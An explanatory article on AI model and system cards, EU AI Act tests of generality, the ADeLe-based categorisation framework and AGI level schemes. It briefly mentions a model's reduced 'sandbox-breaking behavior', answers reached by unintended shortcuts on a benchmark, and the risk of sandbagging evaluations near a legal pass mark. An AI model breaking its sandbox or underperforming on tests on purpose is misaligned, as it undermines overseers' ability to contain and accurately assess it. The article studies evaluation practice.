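# How AI developers report general and predicted capabilities, and why their reports are hard to compare

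## What developers report about a model, and what a comparable report would need

A model report, usually called a model card or system card, is the document that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model is for, which tests the developer ran, how the model scored and what risks the developer found. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, it is often the fullest public account of what the model can do.

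There is no agreed form for that account. Each developer chooses its own tests and the conditions for running them, so two reports may contain few numbers that mean the same thing in both. It is especially hard to compare how wide a range of work models can do and how capable developers expect their next models to be. Neither difficulty is new. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), to which some 75 experts contributed, dealt with general-purpose AI, which it defined as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It said that the capabilities of such AI were hard to define precisely or estimate reliably, and that experts disagreed on how to predict progress.

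### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a record of one or two pages with it. The team, most of it at Google, was concerned about hidden errors. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women. The systems' documentation had not warned users about this. The team noted that makers of electronic components publish datasheets on how a part performs under different test conditions, and that machine learning had no equivalent.

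"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may change performance (such as the age or skin type of the people in a photograph), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. It includes two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model does a single job, so the results can be brief. The smile detector's card, for example, only needs to give the error rate for each group of people. This is a large part of why two pages were enough.

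Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards partly to help prospective users compare models, which they expected would be possible if cards became standard. They also let developers vary the sections to suit the model, and they did not intend the section on how the developer built it to force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques.

The use of model cards spread. Google's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020) offered software with a standard template. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. This is some evidence that readers use the cards, but it only covers models that people download, and the leading developers mostly sell access to theirs over the internet.

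The reports those developers publish in 2026 have little in common with the two-page card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. It covers seven areas: tests under the company's policy on catastrophic risk, cyberattack skills, the handling of harmful requests, safety when the model works as an agent (carrying out many steps on a computer on its own), alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's own welfare, and capabilities. The capabilities chapter takes up about forty pages and includes tests of software engineering, mathematics, computer use, legal work, healthcare and the life sciences. Fable and Mythos are the same model under two names. Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes them in Mythos for customers it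 has vetted.

OpenAI arranges its reports differently. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, has chapters on health, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), monitorability (how far people can tell what the model is doing from its written reasoning) and "preparedness", which is OpenAI's term for its work on dangerous capabilities. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) groups the capabilities that OpenAI tracks under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Much of what OpenAI reports about ordinary work is instead in the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. The announcement's opening gives the gap but neither score. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of an earlier OpenAI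 report, the blogger thezvi remarked that Anthropic's cards contain many things that OpenAI's lack.

Developers' reports have several kinds of readers. Customers want to choose a model, and many rely on a summary such as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, which is written for business readers and gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on an outside index that Anthropic and Google both cite. Regulators look for evidence of compliance, and Anthropic links its September card to an internal framework for meeting California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Forecasters want a series of scores they can extend into the future. Safety researchers want to know whether a model could do serious harm and whether the tests would have revealed it. All of them have to do the comparison themselves or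 find someone who has. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that presents the reports as a pack of trading cards, invites readers to compare models and look for gaps in the reporting.

### Capability, generality and predicted capability

Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. It differs from what the model usually does and from what the developer allows it to do. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a model can perform competently, not how well it performs any one of them. A predicted capability is a developer's dated statement of what a model will be able to do, made before the developer trains or tests it.

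Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model called Heron reports scores out of 100 in four fields: 98 in mathematics, 96 in programming, 94 in law and 32 in medicine. The average is 80. A model that scored 80 in every field would have the same average, but it might be useful to a hospital, while Heron would not be. If a score of 70 marks a competent professional, Heron is competent in three of the four fields, but the average doesn't show how many fields meet that standard or which one falls short. The average also depends on which fields the developer includes. Without medicine, it would be 96.

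Even the score of 32 does not establish what Heron can do in medicine. If a safety filter blocked half of the medical questions, the score reflects the filter as well as the model. The same problem occurs in real reports. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers in a model that are set during training), but a biology test could give them different scores because Fable's safeguards block some of the work. Anthropic therefore notes which of the two it evaluated for each result.

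Claims about overall ability need a rule for weighing one field against another. Whether Heron is more capable overall than a rival depends on how much weight medicine gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, opens its summary of the risks by stating that the model was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5.

Heron's scores also don't include a forecast for later models. A reader can extrapolate from the previous Heron and this one to the next, but the developer hasn't made that prediction. It would make one by stating, before training begins, that the next Heron will score between 50 and 65 in medicine on the same test. If the model then scores 75, anyone can see that the prediction was too low and by how much. A promise of "further gains in medicine" can't be checked this way, because almost any result would be consistent with it.

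### Terms used in testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. For example, Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark consists of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A benchmark is saturated when most new models score near the top, so that it no longer distinguishes between them.

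The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory, prompts and limits during a test. A model with a web browser and room for notes may solve problems that it fails without them, so a score measures the model and the harness together.

Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, more tools, extra attempts or further training. Poor elicitation produces a low score that looks like a lack of ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body of leading developers, lists proper elicitation among the conditions for a valid finding.

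Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers often base predictions on it because they can plan it before training starts, though it doesn't directly measure what the model can do.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

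A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. At Anthropic's CB-1 level, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

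### The case for a common form, and the case against

If every developer reported the same facts in the same way, readers could rank models, see trends, prepare for the next model and check a developer's past claims. Current reports make this difficult even for one company's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores in earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI reruns some older models to allow a comparison, but sometimes it tests later versions of them than the ones it first released. Comparing models from different companies is even harder. For example, Anthropic generally takes its rivals' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards, so one row of a table may contain results from several harnesses.

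Opponents of a fixed reporting form can argue that it would quickly become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the benchmarks in use change fast as models saturate them, and OpenAI has dropped two of its older security tests for that reason. Developers would also have an incentive to train for any test they all had to report, so scores might rise faster than the ability being tested. A full account of compute, harness and training could also reveal secrets to competitors.

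The objection about ageing applies more to a fixed list of benchmarks than to a fixed list of facts about each benchmark. A form could leave the choice of test open and still have fields for the date, model version, harness, number of attempts and tester's name. Secrecy is a harder problem, because developers may want to keep some of those facts private.

### Four questions to ask of any report

1. Is the quantity defined? Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, offer a template: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For Heron this might be average (amount) accuracy (concept) on multiple-choice questions (instances) from one country's medical licensing exams (population). "Strong medical ability" supplies only the concept. The template helps to show where two measurements part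 ways, but Chouldechova and colleagues admit that it gives no guidance on what to measure in the first place or what to decide on the strength of the result.

2. Is the test procedure fixed? Small choices move scores, sometimes after publication. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved check had flagged 11 problems where the model reached the answer in an unintended way, and on a rerun with the leaks removed 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The correction is tiny and it is to Anthropic's credit that it appears at all. A reader comparing two models a quarter of a point apart would still need to know about it.

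3. Who measured it? First-party results come from the model's own developer and third-party results from someone else. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card in-house. Three outside bodies tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, Help Net Security reported: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Outside testing does not remove every doubt. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points out that METR had an early version, which was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

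4. Was anything stated in advance? Developers do name dangerous capabilities ahead of time in their safety policies, but a threshold written in words leaves them to decide, with the scores already in hand, whether a model has reached it. In one of Anthropic's biological trials, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic kept the model below CB-2. thezvi agreed with that decision and asked what higher number would have changed it.

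## A European framework for measuring generality

Whether a model is general has legal consequences in the European Union, because the EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models". These duties, which include documenting the models, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality", can perform many different tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of systems by other developers. The definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market.

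This wording covers both breadth and competence, but the Act doesn't specify how many tasks are enough or what score counts as competent. A regulator therefore needs either a proxy that is easy to check or a way to measure generality itself.

### Size and compute as stand-ins

The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, provide one stand-in for a measure of generality. Under Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its guidance, models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data through self-supervision "should be considered to display significant generality". Parameters are a model's weights. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, so the data doesn't need to be labelled first.

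The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, added training compute as a second proxy for generality. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission links this threshold to Recital 98 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. According to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (2025), an earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The tenfold increase suggests that there is no obvious point at which models become general.

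Both quantities are convenient because a developer knows them without testing the model, but they measure what went into the model, which is only loosely related to what it can do. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. A billion-parameter model therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and a ten-billion-parameter model after 1.7 trillion. The calculation doesn't depend on what the data contained, so a model that only transcribes speech could reach the same total.

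Under the Commission's guidelines, a model above the threshold may fall outside the definition if it lacks significant generality, and one below it may still qualify. The guidelines are also not legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. A developer or regulator who disputes a case therefore still needs some way to show how general the model is.

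### Choosing what to test

In September 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, set up a pool of 15 outside experts to work on such questions. One of the pool's six reports, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposes a direct test of generality with a yes-or-no result. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says that the experts' work informed the guidelines, but the report is an external study and does not state the Commission's position. It leaves the authorities to set the pass mark.

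Burden and colleagues wanted a method that stays close to the legal definition, is easy to apply, is hard to manipulate and remains useful for about two years. Before testing, the tester specifies the model, the kinds of input and output it handles, and any tools it may use. Because tools affect the score, the tester must allow every model the same ones. The tester also excludes models that cannot take instructions for varied tasks at this stage.

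The next step is to choose the abilities. Burden and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence that places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Earlier researchers had adapted it into 14 abilities relevant to AI. Burden and colleagues keep four of these, which they call domains:

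- attention and search: finding relevant items in a stream of information;
- comprehension and compositional expression: understanding meaning and putting ideas into words or another form;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples and learning from instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning: working with numbers and drawing conclusions from premises.

The ten they drop are memory, planning, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, social understanding, awareness of one's own knowledge, physical interaction, image processing, and sound processing. They argue that a model doesn't need all 14 to be general-purpose. Physical interaction, for example, is essential for a robot but irrelevant to many demanding mental tasks.

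### Scoring tasks by what they demand

Burden and colleagues reject averaging a model's benchmark scores within each domain, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a random guess is right. Many also test something other than what their designers intended. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those the questions required. The best match was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine benchmarks had a match of zero.

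The framework instead uses ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that rates each question on each ability it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. All four people who wrote the Joint Research Centre report also co-wrote that paper, so they are recommending their own method.

ADeLe has written scales for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are mental abilities, five are fields of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual a task is and its volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5 or above", with three sample questions at each level. In one classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the person taking the test must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds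 but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Rating by hand would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and then agreed on a level for each question. The correlation between their levels and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

To score a model on one ability, the tester groups the questions by how much of that ability they demand. The tester sets aside any question that demands more of something else, so that a wrong answer to a logic question, for example, is less likely to result from missing medical knowledge. The tester then plots the model's success rate at each level and fits a curve that falls as the demand rises. The model's score is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%.

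Zhou and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of the natural sciences. The model answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, and its curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, which is its score. If a tester added 500 copies of every question at the hardest level, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its score would still be 4.3. The score also depends only on that model's results, so it doesn't change when someone tests a new rival, whereas scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index can.

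A level of 4.3 still does not show whether the model is competent. Burden and colleagues therefore propose recalibrating the scales against people, so that one person in ten can solve a task at level 1, one in 1,000 at level 3, and so on. They suggest collecting answers to hundreds of questions in each domain from people recruited online. They illustrate the principle with older data on addition, anagrams and science questions, sorted by how many people had succeeded, but they did not recalibrate ADeLe, so the scores they report for models are on its original levels.

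### Combining the scores

The last step turns the domain scores into an overall judgement. Burden and colleagues consider three kinds of average, as well as a rule that counts how many domains reach a pass mark. The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the pass mark is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Model A scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.3 in the fourth, while model B scores 0.75 in all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.75, but A passes in only three domains and B passes in all four.

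| Rule | Model A | Model B | Verdict at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by four | 0.75 | 0.75 | Both pass |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the fourth root | 0.68 | 0.75 | Only B passes |
| Harmonic mean: divide four by the sum of 1/score | 0.60 | 0.75 | Only B passes |
| At least three domains at 0.7 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Both pass |
| All four domains at 0.7 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Only B passes |

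A's high scores make up for its low score under the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean penalises the low score, and the harmonic mean penalises it more. With its other scores unchanged, A would need about 0.33 in its weak domain to pass on the geometric mean and 0.42 on the harmonic mean. A would pass the three-of-four rule even with a zero in its weak domain, because that rule ignores how low the fourth score is.

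As with Heron, the average alone hides the weak field. With the four scores, readers could apply whichever rule they preferred.

### Results for 15 models

Burden and colleagues tried the averages on 15 models that Zhou and colleagues had already tested. These are ten of them:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
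| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |

The choice of average hardly matters here, because none of these models has a weakness as deep as model A's. The three averages give the same verdict on all 15 models at every pass mark from 1 to 5, in steps of 0.25. Burden and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic mean, the simplest of the three, may be good enough. That holds for models with even profiles, but the arithmetic mean would not protect a regulator from a very uneven model, which is the case where the rule is needed.

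The pass mark matters much more. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues write that a mark of 4.0 seems to capture the models people would intuitively call general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their table and would fail. Burden and colleagues also recommend that policymakers publish their reasons for any mark they choose and revise it periodically.

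They also varied the number of abilities that must reach the mark. If all of them must, the list of qualifying models shrinks quickly as the mark rises, and changing the required number by one can reverse the result for borderline models. They suggest requiring three domains out of four. However, their test counts up to six abilities, because it splits language into understanding and expression, and reasoning into logical and quantitative, so a regulator would have to say which count applies.

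The table also shows that size is only loosely related to ability. Most of the names end with the number of parameters in billions, so every Llama and DeepSeek model here meets Recital 98's test, including Llama-3.2-1B with its score of 1.61. The DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scores slightly higher than the Llama model with 90 billion. At a pass mark of 4.0, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model counts as general-purpose but the 405-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't. The DeepSeek models are "distilled", meaning they learned from the output of a larger model, and they reason at length before they answer. Zhou and colleagues found that such reasoning raises scores for logic and abstraction, while knowledge depends mostly on size. The framework's four domains include reasoning but not knowledge, which favours the DeepSeek models.

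### Generality as dependence on difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, one of the report's authors, had earlier proposed a different indicator of generality, based on whether a system's success depends only on the difficulty of a task. A fully general system, in this sense, solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. A less general system fails some easy tasks and solves some hard ones, because its success also depends on the kind of task.

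The framework separates how capable a system is from how general it is. Let p(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. Its capability is the area under that curve, C = ∫p(h)dh. The spread, √(2∫h·p(h)dh − C²), is one way to measure how far the curve departs from a sharp drop. Generality is higher when the spread is lower, and the spread is zero for a system that solves every task up to a fixed difficulty and none beyond it.

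Models A and B show the difference. Suppose each score is the highest difficulty the model can manage in that domain, and the domains contain equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty. B solves everything up to difficulty 0.75, so its capability is 0.75 and its spread is zero. A solves everything up to 0.3 and three-quarters of the tasks between 0.3 and 0.9. Its capability is also 0.75, but its spread is √(0.63 − 0.5625), or about 0.26.

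If a model C scores 0.2 in every domain, its spread is also zero, so by this indicator it is as general as B, though far less capable. Under the Joint Research Centre framework, C gets 0.2 on every average and fails. The Act requires some measure of competence, but a combined score mixes evenness with level, so a reader who sees it rise can't tell whether the model became broader or only better at what it already did well.

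The difficulty-based indicator doesn't require choosing domains, but it needs a scale of difficulty that applies to all tasks and a fair sample of tasks. A model that is very poor at medicine will look general if the sample includes no medical tasks. ADeLe could supply the scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper in *Nature*, argues that generality can be distinguished from capability only when capabilities are matched with corresponding demands or difficulties. It suggests that ADeLe profiles could be used to make this distinction.

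### Objections and replies

Burden and colleagues concede that another selection of four domains may be defensible. Leaving out planning looks like a serious gap in 2026, when developers sell models as agents that carry out long tasks. They answer that the benchmarks show whether a model can act towards a goal, but the questions in ADeLe are text puzzles and exam items, which are a weak test of that. The ADeLe Team replies more generally that the initial list of abilities matters little if researchers then check which of them predict a model's results on real tasks. This is a reasonable defence of a research tool that starts with 18 scales, but it is less convincing for a legal test with four fixed domains, because nobody could add the others back if they turned out to matter. Zhou and colleagues themselves call all such taxonomies "culture-laden".

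Human baselines depend on who takes the test. Someone with a science degree will do better on scientific reasoning than someone without one, so Burden and colleagues recommend screening participants and recording their education. The top of the scale is harder to measure, because a tester would need to recruit about 100,000 people to confirm that one person in 100,000 can solve a task. Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on tasks of middling difficulty and extrapolating to harder ones, or giving the hardest tasks to experts. Either would help, but the estimates would be least certain at the levels that the best models reach.

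Recalibration would also change what a pass mark means. On the human scale, a mark of 4.0 would require a 50% chance of success on tasks that one person in 10,000 can solve, far above ordinary competence. Burden and colleagues also mention a "human-normed score of 50%" as a possible mark, so even the unit of the final score is unsettled. On the first of the four questions to ask of any report, the framework defines ability carefully but does not define competence, the word used in the law.

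Burden and colleagues cut the list of abilities from 14 to four, partly because testing them all would burden developers. They also point out that a language model can rate new questions automatically, that others can reuse the scales, and that a single run through the questions measures every ability. A smaller set called ADeLe-Light removes questions with redundant demands, and Zhou and colleagues report consistent results with it. Most of the remaining burden is in the human comparison, which nobody in the project has yet carried out for the full set.

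Developers usually want high scores, but here they may want low ones, because a model that scores below the pass mark avoids the duties for general-purpose models. Burden and colleagues warn that developers may sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, and that test questions may leak into training data. They propose using controlled test sites with restricted access, changing the questions regularly, and rewording them to see whether the model's score changes. They also say that datasets and test code must be public, which is difficult to combine with restricted access, since anyone can train on a public question. They also admit that some of the rules are open to gaming when a model is close to the pass mark.

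### How well ADeLe predicts performance

The best argument for ADeLe would be that its ratings predict what a model can do on tasks it hasn't seen. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor, called an assessor, for each model. The assessor estimates the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, based on the question's ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. In their 2025 preprint, they report that the assessors worked better on unfamiliar tasks than predictors based on the text of the questions.

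The assessor's score is its AUROC, the probability that it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one the model got wrong, with both questions chosen at random. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1.

ADeLe has useful predictive power, but Burden and colleagues overstate it when they write that it "routinely" reached an AUROC of 0.85 or higher. In the ADeLe Team's published figures for the same 15 models, AUROC ranges from 0.775 to 0.882 for new questions from familiar tasks, and five models reach 0.85. For unfamiliar tasks, it ranges from 0.732 to 0.851, with an average of about 0.80, and only GPT-4o reaches 0.85.

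*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, reports about 88% "accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The team's chart gives 0.882 and 0.870 for these two models, but those figures are AUROC scores on familiar tasks. Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, an assessor that always predicts success will be 90% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

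These results support the full set of ratings, but they don't show that four domains are enough to judge whether a model is general. The supplement to the *Nature* version covers other language models as raters and rival lists of abilities. Other researchers have begun to use the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), for instance, uses them to estimate, before a model answers, the risk that it will fail.

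The tests also need to become harder as models improve. The 15 models tested date from early 2025 or before, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The scale stops distinguishing between hard questions at 5, so o1's average of 5.33 could only come from extending the curve beyond the levels in the test. The team has asked other researchers to help build harder versions.

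## Levels of generality and single-number indices

The Joint Research Centre's framework gives a yes-or-no answer, which suits a legal test but gives customers and forecasters little to compare. To summarise a model's overall ability in every report, a developer could instead give a level, such as "competent at most tasks", or a score on a common scale. Most proposals for such levels and scores come from work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

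Claims about AGI show why a reporting format would help. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to a blog post by the consultancy Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Huang never defined the term. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

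### Performance against generality

A team at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known set of levels. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate a system's generality and, separately, its performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people. This gives a grid with five levels of performance and two columns, narrow and general. (A level 0 covers tools without AI.)

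| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
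| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate people. A system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks, including tasks such as learning a new skill, to count as general at that level. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 "competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "emerging" at most other tasks, which put them at level 1 overall.

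Morris and colleagues suggest that model cards should describe this mixture of levels. Heron's card would then list the model as competent in mathematics, programming and law but weaker in medicine, and each rating would compare it with people rather than with a particular benchmark.

The overall level is harder to use because Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say how many a system must pass. They require "most" tasks in one place and the "majority" of a future benchmark in another, then say the required share will probably be very high. They leave the share as an open research question. Heron is competent in three fields out of four, so it would reach level 2 under a majority rule but not under a 90% rule. Morris and colleagues also want testers to keep adding tasks to the benchmark. This would stop developers from training models for a fixed test, but it would make a level awarded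 in one year hard to compare with the same level awarded two years later.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, credits the grid with treating generality explicitly but finds that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels. It also finds that the choice of benchmarks and the certification of results remain tied to Google DeepMind, whose own models would be among those rated. Rivals have little reason to accept this arrangement. OpenAI had its own five-tier scale by July 2024, and "Level 3" meant different things at the two companies. Fortune (2024) called Google DeepMind's grid "very different", and one of OpenAI's tiers, AI that does the work of an organisation, has no counterpart in it.

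### Grades of breadth

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees and shouldn't be treated as binary, and that people need to know how narrow or general a system is before they can forecast its effects. This objection applies more to the grid's two columns, which are what a developer would print, than to the definition behind them, since a range of tasks can be wider or narrower.

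Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five grades, with G.0 for a system that can't perform any task:

- G.1: one task, such as a single game;
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games;
- G.3: several fields that call on different mental abilities, such as language, logic and creative work;
- G.4: the majority of fields of human cognitive work;
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AlphaGo G.1 for generality and Waymo's self-driving car G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that they assess with tools such as a web browser, both get G.3. The grades therefore distinguish a chatbot from a car but not two chatbots of very different strength. Their ratings for autonomy, effect on the surroundings and complexity of goals capture some of that difference, with Claude one step higher on each.

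The step from G.3 to G.4 is the one that matters for current models, and it depends on a list of fields that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't provide. The standard of performance also changes, since a system needs "mastery" of its tasks for G.1 and G.2 but only has to "operate successfully" for G.3. Developers could start reporting grades now with almost no work, but two developers could give equally broad models different grades and both could defend their choice.

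### Levels for separate abilities

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, rates nine abilities separately in its AI Capability Indicators. Six concern thinking and communication: language, solving problems, creativity, dealing with other people, learning and remembering, and critical thinking, which includes awareness of one's own thinking. The other three are vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. Each ability has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving pages for a web search, and level 5 requires AI to match every aspect of the human ability.

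About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists helped build the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* defines a rating as the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. Formal tests support some ratings, especially in language and vision. Good tests of creativity and social interaction don't exist yet, so experts rate those abilities using their own judgement.

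The indicators would give a reader nine ratings, each with a plain description, which is more informative than a single grade. However, they rate the state of the art across all AI, including robots, and the OECD warns that a particular system may lack part of an ability that the field has reached. A developer could use the descriptions to rate its own model, but the OECD did not design them for that. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so the same level in two abilities may represent different standards. The ratings also go out of date quickly. The OECD settled them in November 2024 and planned the first update for the beginning of 2026.

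### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns a list of abilities into a score for an individual model. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Like the Joint Research Centre framework, it starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, but it keeps ten abilities, including knowledge, memory, vision and hearing. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2 points each. A model with 100 points would be an AGI.

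| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

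The total rose by 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the gains were uneven across abilities. Ten of the points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, while scores for long-term memory and speed did not improve. GPT-5 had full marks in two abilities and zero in another, so a reader who saw only its total of 57% might wrongly suppose that it was a little over halfway to human level in every ability.

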